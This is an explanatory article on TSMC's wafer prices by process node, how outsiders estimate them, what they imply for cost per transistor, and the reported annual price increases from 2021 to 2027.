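# TSMC wafer prices by process node and their annual increases

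## What a wafer price is and how outsiders estimate it

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest foundry, a company that manufactures chips other companies design. By its own count, it made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025. Those products include nearly all the leading AI accelerators, the processor modules that companies use to train and run AI models. TSMC publishes no price list. Every public figure for what it charges is a leak, an analyst's estimate or the output of a model, and these figures can differ by a third or more.

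TSMC sells processed wafers, which are silicon discs 300 mm (12 inches) across that each carry many copies of the customer's circuit. Each copy, once cut out, is a die, and the share of dies that work is the yield. A customer normally pays for the whole wafer, so two customers with the same wafer price can have quite different costs per working chip. If transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre of die, rises faster than the wafer price, the cost per transistor falls. An accelerator also needs packaging. TSMC's CoWoS process, which is priced separately from the logic wafer, joins the logic dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in one module.

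Wafer prices vary by process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. TSMC calls its recent nodes N7, N5, N3, N2 and A16, and the press writes 7 nm, 5 nm and so on. The numbers are labels and don't measure anything on the chip. The market researcher IC Insights, in a note on the trade site Evertiq, warned that companies define generations differently and that marketing can influence the definition. A node name also covers a family of processes. N3 includes the variants N3E and N3P, and Nvidia's "4 nm" B200 is made on a process in the N5 family. TSMC classes 7 nm and newer nodes as advanced and older ones as mature.

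Customers commit to a node early. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that designers work from a process design kit that the factory supplies for one of its processes. Moving a finished design to another node or foundry means redoing much of that work, so customers and foundries have reason to negotiate within long relationships.

### Price, cost and average

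The wafer price is what the customer pays TSMC, while the wafer cost is what TSMC spends to make the wafer, including depreciation, which spreads the cost of equipment and buildings over several years. TSMC's *2025Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements* show that production costs fell from 44% of revenue the year before to 40%, raising gross profit from 56% to 60%. At that 60% average margin, a $20,000 wafer would cost about $8,000 to make. But the margin on a given node can differ widely from the average, and TechSpot's *How profitable are TSMC's nodes* points out that TSMC breaks out only revenue by node, not expenses or profit.

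TSMC's quoted price can differ from the realised price, which is what a customer pays after discounts and surcharges. A Reuters investigation reprinted in the Taipei Times (2024) gives an example. Intel had turned to TSMC for chips that it designed but could not produce itself. Four people with knowledge of the agreement told Reuters that TSMC had offered Intel about 40% off 3 nm wafers priced at $23,000. TSMC withdrew the discount after Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, spoke publicly twice in 2021 about the risk of depending on factories in Taiwan. Intel's price rose by two-thirds, from about $13,800 to $23,000, for reasons unrelated to the technology.

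Neither company addressed those figures. Intel spoke of a "healthy business relationship today" and objected in general terms to the use of rumours and leaked materials, while TSMC called Intel an important customer. Reuters gave no date for the $23,000, and since the quarrel began before 3 nm wafers were in volume production, the figure was probably a price for future delivery. Even with those doubts, the episode shows that there is no single "N3 price" for outsiders to find, because prices differ by customer, variant, volume and date.

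The average selling price is wafer revenue divided by wafers shipped, and it covers all nodes unless one is specified. Wccftech's *TSMC Earned $1,634 Revenue/Wafer In 2020 With A 54% Global Market Share* gives that average in its title and cites an estimate of $12,500 for a 5 nm wafer. Both numbers can be right because the average includes cheap wafers from old nodes and is probably per 200 mm equivalent wafer, which has less than half the area of a 300 mm wafer.

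Average revenue per wafer can also rise when no customer pays higher prices. If TSMC sells more 5 nm wafers and fewer 28 nm ones, its revenue per wafer goes up, which is called the mix effect. In the Evertiq note, IC Insights linked the 2020 jump in TSMC's revenue per wafer to this effect, because TSMC was then the only pure-play foundry making both 7 nm and 5 nm chips. A like-for-like increase is a rise in the price of the same wafer on the same node for the same customer. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* attributes revenue growth partly to a higher average selling price, which could reflect the mix effect, like-for-like increases, or both.

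### Leaks, and how one source becomes many

Most wafer prices in the news come from someone in the supply chain who talks to a reporter at DigiTimes, Commercial Times or Nikkei. These leaks can reveal what TSMC asked a particular customer to pay, but readers seldom learn what the source saw. The source may have seen a quotation rather than an invoice, or assumed that one customer's terms applied to everyone. Some sources also have an interest in what price is reported. For instance, a chip designer about to raise its own prices can use reports of expensive wafers to justify the increase.

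Repetition makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In one harmless case, TrendForce's *Intel CEO’s Missteps Reportedly offended TSMC, Leading to a Canceled 40% Discount* (2024) retold the Intel story and credited Reuters. But TrendForce also does market research, through a team separate from its news desk, so a reader who later sees "$23,000, according to TrendForce" could easily mistake it for a second estimate.

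Articles that repeat a price from the same source add no new evidence for it, and some don't credit the original source at all. In 2020 a blogger known as RetiredEngineer posted a table of TSMC prices by node. 3DTested's *TSMC’s Estimated Wafer Prices Revealed* repeated its figure of nearly $17,000 for a 5 nm wafer while guessing at where the table came from. The figure matches a think tank's model, described below. Wccftech's *TSMC US Expansion Crushes Chip Margins* took statistics by the research firm SemiAnalysis from an analyst's post on X.

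### Analysts' notes

Banks, consultancies and research firms estimate wafer prices as one input to larger forecasts. The $12,500 estimate for 5 nm came from one such firm, IBS, in 2019. SemiAnalysis sells institutional customers a model of the foundry industry that covers wafer shipments, selling prices, utilisation and margins, with quarterly forecasts to 2030. It combines company filings, customs data and primary research with "wafers-per-tool" models, which estimate a factory's output from the machines in it.

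An estimate that has to fit several kinds of data at once is much better evidence than a lone leak, but outsiders mostly cannot check it. The workings are behind a paywall, and press reports often leave out whether a number is a quoted price, a realised price or an average. How precise an estimate needs to be also depends on its intended reader. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* comes with "tiered stock positioning", a ranking of shares for investors. An investor forecasting TSMC's profits needs an average price that is roughly right, and an analyst can supply that without knowing any single contract well.

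### Building a price up from costs

The most widely repeated 5 nm wafer price, $16,988, comes from *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The report calculated it without any observed wafer prices, as an intermediate step in explaining why advanced AI chips are more cost-effective than older ones and what that means for export controls. The table behind the figure appears in CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*, a repost of a TechSpot article. The table gives a selling price, though the headline says "costs."

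The calculation goes like this:

1. CSET took 23 TSMC factory sites, divided the initial investment in each by the number of wafers it could process in a year, and fitted an exponential trend over time. The trend gave the investment per wafer of yearly capacity at the date when each node entered mass production. For 5 nm this was $16,746.
2. It assumed that capital loses 25.29% of its remaining value each year. For 5 nm, new in 2020, the capital used up per wafer was $16,746 × 0.2529 = $4,235. For 7 nm, already a year and a half old when 2020 began, the original $14,267 had shrunk to about $9,200, and 25.29% of that is $2,330.
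3. TSMC's accounts for 2004 to 2018 divide revenue into 24.93% depreciation, 39.16% other costs and 35.91% operating profit. CSET applied the same division to every node. If $4,235 is 24.93% of the price, the price is $4,235 ÷ 0.2493 = $16,988.

So the price is K × d ÷ s, where K is the investment per wafer, d is the depreciation rate and s is depreciation's share of revenue. Oddly, this formula implies that a node's price falls by a quarter every year as its equipment ages, so the same 5 nm wafer would have come out at about $12,700 a year later.

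Scotten Jones, whose firm IC Knowledge sold cost models to chip companies, took the method apart that November. The depreciation rate, wrote Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, "makes no sense". TSMC writes off equipment in equal parts over five years and facilities over ten, so even a brand-new 5 nm factory loses a little under 20% of its value a year, and after year five the equipment charge drops to zero. The effect on the answer is large. With 20% in place of 25.29% and everything else unchanged, CSET's formula gives about $13,400. (Jones also prints the share of other costs as 36.16%, which looks like a slip, since the three shares then add up to only 97%. That share does not enter the price.)

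The other main objection is that margins change as a process ages. When a process is new, depreciation is heavy and the gross margin is low. Once the equipment is paid off, Jones argues, the cost of making a wafer falls by more than half, and foundries typically do not pass all of the saving on to customers. Depreciation is therefore a larger share of revenue on a new node than the company average, so dividing by the average share makes the estimated price too high. On an old node the estimate is too low, because little capital is left to depreciate while customers still pay well above cost. Jones finds CSET's 5 nm price too high and its 90 nm price too low, though not "off by an order of magnitude". The investment data have also been criticized, because TSMC's announced figures are often aspirational and it equips a factory over several years.

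Jones is right about margins, and other sources support the claim. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* quotes Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, telling analysts in 2026 that after full depreciation "the gross profit margins are generally very high". In TechSpot's model of TSMC's nodes, 3 nm and 5 nm lost money in 2023.

Jones's alternative is harder to judge. It starts from a step-by-step process flow for each node, adds up the costs of equipment, starting wafers, labour, maintenance, utilities and consumables, then applies a margin that varies by node. Jones reports an excellent match with TSMC's filings for every quarter from 2000 to mid-2020, but the filings give company totals, so an overestimate for one node can offset an underestimate for another. Customers who buy wafers also compare the prices they pay with the model's, which would be a stronger test if the comparisons were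 public. Jones was also selling a rival product. The article ends by referring readers to the company's website and gives no 5 nm price of its own.

That product, the Strategic Cost and Price Model, now belongs to the analysis firm TechInsights. The firm's newsletter, *The Chip Insider* (2025), promotes it as a "definitive answer" on the cost of American and Taiwanese wafers. The model is also the basis for TechInsights' *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026), a five-part series on the 5, 3 and 2 nm nodes. TechInsights says the 5 nm instalment projects quarterly wafer prices to 2035.

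Even a careful cost model depends on accounting choices. A contributor to the SemiWiki forum modeled a factory that costs $40 billion and makes 600,000 wafers a year, with 80% of the money spent on equipment, buildings depreciated over 20 years and running costs of $2,000 per wafer. For the same factory and the same cash spending, a wafer costs about $13,300 if the equipment is depreciated over five years and about $9,300 if it is depreciated over eight.

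### Dividing revenue by wafers

The remaining approach starts from the share of wafer revenue that TSMC reports for each advanced node every quarter. Dividing a node's revenue by the number of wafers shipped on it gives the average realised price after discounts.

The research organisation Epoch AI has compiled the revenue figures in *AI Chip Components*, a dataset on the parts that go into AI accelerators. TSMC does not publish wafer counts by node, but Epoch AI quotes SemiAnalysis's estimates for 3 nm in 2025. Combining the revenue and wafer figures gives the following.

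| Quarter of 2025 | 3 nm revenue | Estimated wafers | Implied price per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.87 billion | 215,000 | $22,700 |
| Second | $6.03 billion | 285,000 | $21,200 |
| Third | $6.64 billion | 300,000 | $22,100 |
| Fourth | $8.01 billion | 385,000 | $20,800 |
| Whole year | $25.55 billion | 1,185,000 | $21,600 |

The quarterly swings are more likely to come from errors in the wafer counts than from real price changes, so the full-year figure is the better one to use. If SemiAnalysis counts 5% too few wafers, however, the full-year price will still come out about 5% too high. SemiAnalysis also estimates selling prices, and if it used an assumed price to help produce its wafer counts, the check is less independent than it looks.

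Epoch AI's own wafer counts, which run from 244,000 in the first quarter to 400,000 in the fourth, cannot be used to test the $20,000 price, because Epoch AI calculated them by dividing revenue by that price. Epoch AI finds that its counts are 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's and suggests that a true average price above $20,000 could be part of the reason.

These are the prices that Epoch AI assumes for 2024 and 2025:

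| Node | Median | Range (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | $17,500 | $16,000 to $19,000 |
| 4 nm | $18,500 | $16,000 to $20,000 |
| 3 nm | $20,000 | $17,000 to $22,000 |

The ranges are inputs to Epoch AI's simulation, so they reflect its judgement rather than a statistical result. That judgement varies somewhat within the same document, which uses a 3 nm median of about $19,000 when it adds up spending on components. The $21,600 from the revenue check falls inside the 3 nm range but near the top. Intel's two prices fall outside it, one on each side, but they don't contradict it because the range is for an average and Intel's prices were one customer's terms. The 5 nm median can't confirm CSET's $16,988, because the median is an estimate for 2024 and 2025 and CSET's figure is for 2020.

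### How much weight each method can bear

The revenue check is the best way to estimate the average price of a recent node, because TSMC discloses the revenue itself and only the wafer count is uncertain. It cannot show what Nvidia or any other AI chip designer pays. Epoch AI estimates that Apple alone probably uses more 3 nm wafers than Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together use for their accelerators, so the 3 nm average depends heavily on what Apple pays.

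Detailed cost models such as TechInsights' rank next. They are the best guide to what TSMC spends and to how margins change as a node ages, but they don't show discounts like Intel's. CSET's shortcut is less reliable than these models and is best treated as a rough order-of-magnitude estimate. Analysts' notes also rank below the detailed models when they give a price without a method, though the revenue check depends on their wafer counts.

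Leaks are the weakest evidence of general price levels but the best evidence of a single contract, because no other source covers individual contracts. How far to trust a leak then depends on the quality of the reporting. The Intel figures are much more credible than an unsourced price copied by twenty websites, because they came from four people with knowledge of the agreement and both companies had a chance to reply.

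## Reported prices from 90 nm to A16 and the cost per transistor they imply

TSMC's wafer prices rose slowly for a decade, then steeply from the 10 nm generation on. The longest public series comes from DigiTimes, whose industry sources put 3 nm wafers above $20,000 in November 2022. The article is paywalled, and its prices for older nodes reached English readers through RetiredEngineer, the blogger who had posted the 2020 price table. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Will Reportedly Charge $20,000 Per 3nm Wafer* gives the series as $2,000 at 90 nm, $2,600 at 40 nm, $3,000 at 28 nm, $6,000 at N10 and $10,000 at N7.

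CSET estimated similar prices for 2020, at $5,992 for 10 nm and $9,346 for 7 nm. It put 16/12 nm at $3,984. The match may be a coincidence, because the DigiTimes figures may be launch prices. Tom's Hardware calls them current but prints each node's launch year beside them, and CSET's formula would put a 10 nm wafer at about $13,400 at launch. About $10,000 is still a reasonable working figure for N7.

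### N5 and N4

The N5 family, which includes N4, has mattered most for AI so far, because TSMC makes Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips on it. CSET estimated a 2020 wafer price of $16,988, which is 26% higher than the average selling price of $13,495 that the research firm The Information Network estimated for that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Expected to Charge $25,000 per 2nm Wafer*. The lower estimate is more plausible, because correcting the depreciation rate that Jones criticised reduces CSET's price to about $13,400.

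DigiTimes gave $16,000 in 2022, but by 2024 the reports had diverged again. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* put N4 and N5 wafers at around $15,000. AleksandarK's *TSMC to Raise Wafer Prices by 10% in 2025, Customers Seemingly Agree* cited a Morgan Stanley note that put N4 at $18,000, rising to about $20,000. The note described $20,000 as 25% more than some customers paid in early 2021, which implies a price of $16,000 then and matches the DigiTimes figure. The note also covered AI customers, including Nvidia, so $18,000 is probably the better guide to what an AI chip designer paid in 2024.

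### N3: from $20,000 to $27,000

Within weeks, Patel and Ahmad (2022) flatly denied DigiTimes' $20,000 figure in *TSMC’s 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis. They also repeated rumours that the N3E variant would cost about 35% more than N5. If they meant that $20,000 was too high, the rumoured premium implies that N5 cost less than about $14,800, which fits The Information Network's series better than DigiTimes'.

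Estimates nonetheless stayed around $20,000 until late 2025. The Information Network estimated $19,865, Tom's Hardware gave around $18,500 in 2024, and Morgan Stanley's note that year gave $20,000 or more. TrendForce's *TSMC to Implement a Significant Price Hike* (2025) still gave about $20,000 in September 2025. A month later, the Taiwanese outlet Investor.com, citing supply-chain sources, put the N3 variants at $25,000 to $27,000.

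A chart by SemiVision, described in techovedas' *Breaking Down the Cost*, shows the N3 wafer price starting at about $20,000 in 2023 and falling slightly by 2026. That decline is hard to reconcile with the reports of scarce capacity and rising N3 prices in 2026.

### N2: one price, two premiums

The Information Network originally forecast $24,570 for N2. TechSpot reported that the $30,000 figure came in 2024 from Taiwan's Commercial Times, whose industry sources said TSMC would charge more than that, and that a year earlier the consultancy IBS had already estimated that a 2 nm wafer would cost 50% more than a 3 nm one and twice as much as a 4 or 5 nm one.

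In autumn 2025 the premium came into dispute. EE Times reported that N2 would cost over 50% more than N3, and SemiWiki carried an article with the same claim. Investor.com then reported a premium of only 10–20%. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) lays out both sets of numbers, and they agree on N2. EE Times had $30,000 or more, Investor.com roughly $30,000. They disagree about N3:

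- On a $20,000 base, $30,000 is a 50% premium.
- On a base of $25,000 to $27,000, $30,000 is a premium of 11–20%.

Mixing the two produces a price that neither outlet reported. PhoneArena added 10–20% to the $20,000 base to get $22,000 to $24,000 for N2, then gave Investor.com's higher base later in the same article. TechNode reported that TSMC had settled on about $30,000, but it used the same N3 range as Investor.com, so it probably drew on the same source. Wccftech relayed DigiTimes' figure of "near" $30,000 from a paywalled report.

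The higher N3 base price is better supported. The revenue check gave an average realised price of $21,600 for 2025. Since discounts make that average lower than the quoted price, a $20,000 quotation is consistent with it only if SemiAnalysis counted about 7% too few wafers. Apple has a large weight in the average and probably gets better terms than most customers, so quotations in the mid-$20,000s for others are plausible.

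The reported N2 price has hardly changed since. In August 2026, 董's *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？* on Wallstreetcn gave a starting price of $30,000, still 10–20% above N3. But the same article reports that TSMC raised some N3 prices by up to 15% in mid-2026. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) had anticipated that increase in June. A 15% increase would bring a $26,000 N3 wafer to $29,900, leaving almost no premium for N2. Either the increase covers only part of N3, or the 10–20% figure dates from 2025.

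The price of an N2 wafer may rise above $30,000. 金融界's *再涨价！消息称台积电先进晶圆价格2027Q1拟计划再上调6%~8%* (2026) relays a Korean report of a further 6–8% increase in the price of TSMC's newest wafers in early 2027. The Japanese foundry Rapidus plans to charge less, around $20,000 for a 2 nm-class wafer from 2027, according to Shilov's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC* (2026).

### The $45,000 wafer

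The best-known price for A16, the node after N2, comes from a report that did not name A16. In mid-2025 Commercial Times repeated its earlier price of $30,000 for a 2 nm wafer and added a rumour of up to $45,000 for more advanced nodes, which TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) called "future nodes". Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* assigns the higher price to A16, reasoning that it was too early to discuss prices for the following node, A14. PhoneArena took the rumour to mean 1.4 nm, which is A14. TechSpot's *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%* applies it to both nodes.

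A16 should certainly cost more than N2, because TSMC adds steps to deliver power from the back of the chip. It builds the transistors as usual, bonds the wafer face-down to a blank carrier, grinds the silicon down to a few micrometres and lays the power wiring on the exposed side. It is unclear whether these steps justify a 50% higher price. In August 2026, 李 wrote in *专为AI高性能计算设计，台积电1.6nm级A16工艺目标Q4量产* that TSMC planned to start A16 production in the fourth quarter, but gave no price. The $45,000 figure comes from a single rumour and is best treated as an upper limit.

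| Node | Price per wafer | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | $2,000 | DigiTimes, via Tom's Hardware | 2022 |
| 40 nm | $2,600 | DigiTimes | 2022 |
| 28 nm | $3,000 | DigiTimes | 2022 |
| 16/12 nm | $3,984 | CSET (model) | 2020 |
| N10 | $5,992 | CSET (model) | 2020 |
| N10 | $6,000 | DigiTimes | 2022 |
| N7 | $9,346 | CSET (model) | 2020 |
| N7 | $10,000 | DigiTimes | 2022 |
| N5 | $13,495 | The Information Network, via Tom's Hardware | estimate for 2020 |
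| N5 | $16,988 | CSET (model) | 2020 |
| N5 | $16,000 | DigiTimes | 2022 |
| N5 and N4 | about $15,000 | Tom's Hardware | 2024 |
| N4 | $18,000 | Morgan Stanley, via AleksandarK | 2024 |
| N3 | over $20,000 | DigiTimes | 2022 |
| N3 | $19,865 | The Information Network | by 2024 |
| N3 | about $18,500 | Tom's Hardware | 2024 |
| N3 | $20,000 or more | Morgan Stanley | 2024 |
| N3 | about $20,000 | EE Times, via TrendForce | October 2025 |
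| N3 | $25,000 to $27,000 | Investor.com, via TrendForce | October 2025 |
| N2 | $24,570 (forecast) | The Information Network | by 2024 |
| N2 | over $30,000 | Commercial Times, via TechSpot | 2024 |
| N2 | about $30,000 | Investor.com, via TrendForce | October 2025 |
| N2 | from $30,000 | 董 | August 2026 |
| "Future nodes", often read as A16 | up to $45,000 | Commercial Times, via TrendForce | June 2025 |

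### Cost per transistor

Only working dies count towards the cost per transistor:

cost per transistor = P ÷ (n × T × Y)

The cost per transistor is P/(nTY), where P is the wafer price, n the number of dies on the wafer, T the number of transistors on each die and Y the yield. For example, Nvidia's AD102 graphics chip is made on an N5-family process and has an area of 608 mm². Tom's Hardware estimates that about 90 of these dies fit on a wafer, so at $16,000 per wafer each die costs about $178. Each has 76.3 billion transistors, so a billion transistors cost $2.33 if every die works and $3.33 if 70% do.

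If two nodes have equal yields, the ratio of their costs per transistor is the ratio of new to old wafer price divided by the ratio of new to old density. N2 fits about 15% more transistors in the same area than N3E. If an N2 wafer costs $30,000 and an N3 wafer $20,000, the cost per transistor rises by a factor of 1.5 ÷ 1.15, or about 30%. If the N3 wafer costs $26,000, the cost per transistor barely changes. The break-even N3 price is $30,000 ÷ 1.15, or about $26,100, which is in the middle of Investor.com's range. Because the N2 premium is disputed, so is whether N2 raises the cost per transistor, and the answer can differ from one customer to the next.

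| Step | Prices | Density gain | Change in cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 to N3, logic only | $16,000 to $20,000 | 1.6× | −22% |
| N5 to N3, typical chip | $16,000 to $20,000 | 1.3× | −4% |
| N5 to N3, typical chip | $13,495 to $19,865 | 1.3× | +13% |
| N3 to N2 | $20,000 to $30,000 | 1.15× | +30% |
| N3 to N2 | $26,000 to $30,000 | 1.15× | about 0% |
| N2 to A16 | $30,000 to $45,000 | 1.08× to 1.10× | +36% to +39% |

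李 reported that A16 is 8–10% denser than N2P, a variant of N2. To match the cost per transistor of a $30,000 N2 wafer, an A16 wafer would have to cost no more than about $33,000. A16 also offers 8–10% more speed at the same power, or 15–20% less power at the same speed.

### Why headline density overstates the gain

The first two rows of the table use the same prices and differ only in what the chip contains. TSMC's advertised density gain of 1.6 to 1.7 times from N5 to N3 applies to logic, the circuits that compute. SRAM, the fast on-chip memory, and analog circuits shrink much less. Before N3 launched, TechInsights warned in *Fewer Find 3nm Worth the Wait* that memory density would improve by less than 1.3 times.

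The result was worse. Patel and Ahmad found that the SRAM cell shrank by only about 5% in N3B, the original version of N3, and not at all in N3E, where it measures 0.021 μm², the same as in N5. TSMC gave up the smaller cell to improve yield. It also simplified the patterning of some layers in N3E, which reduced density further, and TechInsights' *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* adds that the design techniques TSMC used to recover some of the lost density did not help SRAM.

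A chip that is 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog by area would shrink from 100 units of area to 79 on N3E. The logic, at 1.6 times the density, shrinks from 50 units to 31, the SRAM stays at 30, and the analog part shrinks from 20 to 18 at the 1.1 times density that TSMC first advertised for N3. The whole chip is then about 1.26 times as dense, close to the 1.3 that Patel and Ahmad give for such a chip. With their 35% price increase, the cost per transistor is roughly flat.

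Their best case is a 56% density gain, measured on an Arm processor core with the densest transistor arrangement. That cuts the cost per transistor by about 15%, which they call the weakest improvement for a major process in over 50 years. N2's 15% density gain is already a chip-wide average, so the fair comparison is with 1.3x, not 1.6x.

N5 also fell short of its advertised logic density. TSMC advertised an 84% gain over N7, but Patel and Ahmad, citing the publication Angstronomics, put the real gain at about 52%. At DigiTimes' prices, an N5 transistor is 13% cheaper than an N7 one if the advertised gain is right, but 5% more expensive if the lower figure is. Chen, in *Declining density scaling trend for TSMC nodes*, found that density gains had fallen short of the traditional doubling per node since the step from 7 to 5 nm, and shrank again at 3 nm.

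### Yield

The comparisons so far assume that the same share of dies works on both nodes, but new processes usually start with more defects. If 80% of a customer's dies work on N3 and 70% on N2, the step from $26,000 to $30,000 raises the cost per working transistor by about 15% instead of leaving it about the same.

Large dies have the lowest yields, because each one is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, yield is e^(−A×D), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 90% of 1 cm² phone chips work but only 45% of 8 cm² accelerator dies. Designers reduce this loss by switching off the faulty parts of a die so that it can still be sold. The 90% SRAM yield reported for N2 is therefore little help in estimating the yield of a large AI chip.

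Creative Strategies models a large AI die, including yield, and estimates that a billion transistors cost about $5.40 on N5 and about twice as much on A16, at $11, with a plausible range from the high single digits to the low teens. Wafer prices of $16,000 and $45,000, combined with the typical-chip density gains above, imply an increase of only about 73%, so the model must use a lower yield on A16, a smaller density gain or a larger price increase. Creative Strategies puts more weight on the upward trend than on the dollar figures.

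### Did cheaper transistors end at 28 nm or at N3?

Zvi Or-Bach, who runs the 3D-chip company MonolithIC 3D, argued in 2014 that 28 nm was the last node to make transistors cheaper. He later supported this in *Moore’s Law did indeed stop at 28nm* with an IBS table in which the cost of a logic gate rises with each generation after 28 nm. The conclusion suited Or-Bach's company, which offers an alternative to shrinking transistors. It also suited the event where IBS showed its table, which was for FD-SOI, a technology that competes with the FinFET transistors of the newer nodes.

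Google, a chip buyer, provided stronger support. According to Or-Bach, Google's Milind Shah said at the 2023 IEDM engineering conference that the cost of a transistor had fallen 30% with each generation until 28 nm and had stayed flat since. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* says Shah showed an increase since 28 nm. PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* questions the claim but describes 5 nm and 3 nm as only slightly more expensive.

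Creative Strategies dates the break much later, saying the cost-per-transistor framework held through N3E and failed at N2 and A16, although the savings had already become marginal. CSET's figures also show savings after 28 nm. DVHardware explains that CSET's price per chip is for one fixed design, a hypothetical GPU with the specifications of Nvidia's Tesla P100. Because the design is fixed, the price tracks the cost per transistor. It falls from $331 at 16/12 nm to $274 at 10 nm and $233 at 7 nm, then rises slightly to $238 at 5 nm.

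DigiTimes' prices also suggest that transistors became cheaper. Wafer prices rise by a factor of 3.3 from 28 nm to N7, and CSET's numbers imply that chips per wafer rise by the same factor from 16/12 nm to 7 nm alone, so any density gained between 28 and 16 nm lowered the cost per transistor.

The disagreement is partly about what to measure the reductions against. CSET's reductions of 17% and 15% are real savings but well below 30%, so Shah is right that the old rate had stalled, even if costs kept falling slowly. The result also depends on when the prices are compared. CSET uses what a customer would have paid in 2020, when the older nodes had become cheaper. If each node is compared at its launch, the same formula gives reductions of more than a third at every step to 5 nm, but only with the depreciation rate that Jones rejected. In late 2025, when a customer could choose between N4 at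 about $20,000 per wafer and N3 at about $26,000, a typical chip cost about 6% more per transistor on N3, since N4 had already shrunk N5 designs by 6%.

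## Annual price increases for wafers, CoWoS packaging and Arizona production

TSMC also raises the price of wafers after a node has launched. These increases were modest until 2024 and have since become larger and more frequent. TSMC has not confirmed any of the percentages, which all come from supply-chain reports or bank forecasts.

### Increases by year

The Morgan Stanley note that AleksandarK cited covers the longest period. Its 4 nm prices imply an increase of 12.5% between early 2021 and 2024, then a single increase of 11%. For 2025, the bank expected increases of up to 10% on N4 and N5 and 4% on N3. It expected none on mature nodes such as 16 nm, where TSMC had spare capacity. Phone makers resisted the increases more than AI customers, and the talks with Apple were difficult.

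DigiTimes reported price increases of 5–10% on N5, N4 and N3 for 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes*, the increase was 5% for phone processors, 7% for CPUs and 10% for large AI chips. Customers who bought wafers on old nodes along with new ones could get better terms.

A second round of price increases came within the year. According to The Next Web's *TSMC does not rule out price rises*, TrendForce reported in May 2026 that TSMC was considering a 15% increase on 3 nm wafers for the second half, with a further 5–10% to follow. In June, TechNode also reported an increase of up to 15% and added that TSMC could not fill its orders even with capacity for 160,000 to 175,000 3 nm wafers a month. These reports may share a source. By August, 董 described the increase as already in effect on some N3 wafers.

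The most detailed report on 2027 comes from Nikkei, whose sources gave these terms in July 2026:

- Advanced nodes rise by a base of 5–10%, depending on the node and the customer.
- Mature nodes, including 28, 16 and 12 nm, rise by up to 10%.
- Customers who want more high-performance chips than they originally committed to pay another 10–15% on the extra volume.

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* adds that TSMC finished negotiating in July but delayed the new prices until the start of 2027, which gave customers time to adjust their own prices. J.P. Morgan forecasts a similar increase of 8–10% for advanced nodes in 2027, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Plans Up to 10% Price Hikes in 2027* (2026).

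Successive increases compound, so an N3 wafer that cost $20,000 would cost $23,000 after a 15% increase and $24,150 to $25,300 after a further 5–10%. A customer ordering beyond its commitment would pay roughly $26,450 to $28,750 for each extra wafer. If N3 instead started at the $25,000 to $27,000 that Investor.com reported, the same two increases would raise its price above $30,000, the reported price of N2, even without the surcharge.

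Reports from the autumn of 2026 give larger numbers on weaker evidence. The lone Korean report relayed by 金融界 puts the 6–8% increase for early 2027 on top of the 10–20% that TSMC had already decided on, which compounds to 17–30%. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported in November that Taiwanese chip designers had begun to receive notices of increases between 10% and more than 20% from TSMC and other foundries, but it does not separate TSMC's increases from the others. TrendForce's forecast of 5–20% for 2027 likewise covers the whole foundry industry. TrendForce expects the steepest increases on 200 mm wafers, which leading AI chips do not use, so the top of that range is a poor guide to price increases for N3 or N2.

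TSMC may also be tightening its payment terms. According to TechSpot, the Chinese site Kuai Keji reported that TSMC now sets a credit limit for each customer and wants cash for any part of an order above it. TSMC also reportedly considers the progress of a customer's data centres before allocating capacity. That detail is credible because TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in July that the company checks data centre buildings and racks to make sure its chips do not end up in inventory. A cash requirement does not change the wafer price, but it favours rich customers over start-ups.

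In the table, a dash means that there is no usable figure, which is different from an unchanged price.

| Period | Advanced nodes | Mature nodes | CoWoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 to 2024 | N4: about 12.5% in total for some customers (reported) | – | Increases in 2022 and 2023, size unknown (reported) |
| 2025 | N4 and N5: up to 10%; N3: 4% (forecast) | 16 nm: none (forecast) | 20% over 2025 and 2026 together (forecast) |
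| 2026, from January | N5, N4 and N3: 5–10% (reported) | – | Included in the 20% above |
| 2026, second half | N3: up to 15% (reported) | – | Further increase, size unknown (reported) |
| 2027 | Base of 5–10%, plus 10–15% on extra high-performance volume (reported); 8–10% (forecast) | Up to 10% (reported) | Further increase, size unknown (reported) |
| 2027, weaker evidence | 6–8% on the newest wafers, on top of 10–20% (reported) | – | – |

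### Why the average price rises faster

SemiAnalysis calculates that TSMC's average selling price rose about 133% from 2019 to 2025, or about 15% a year. No reported price series for a single node rose nearly that fast. For an AI customer on N4, combining the reported prices and increases gives a wafer price of $16,000 in early 2021, $20,000 in 2025, $22,000 in 2026 and $23,100 to $24,200 in 2027. That is 6–7% a year, even with the higher 10% increase for AI chips in 2026 rather than the 5% for phones.

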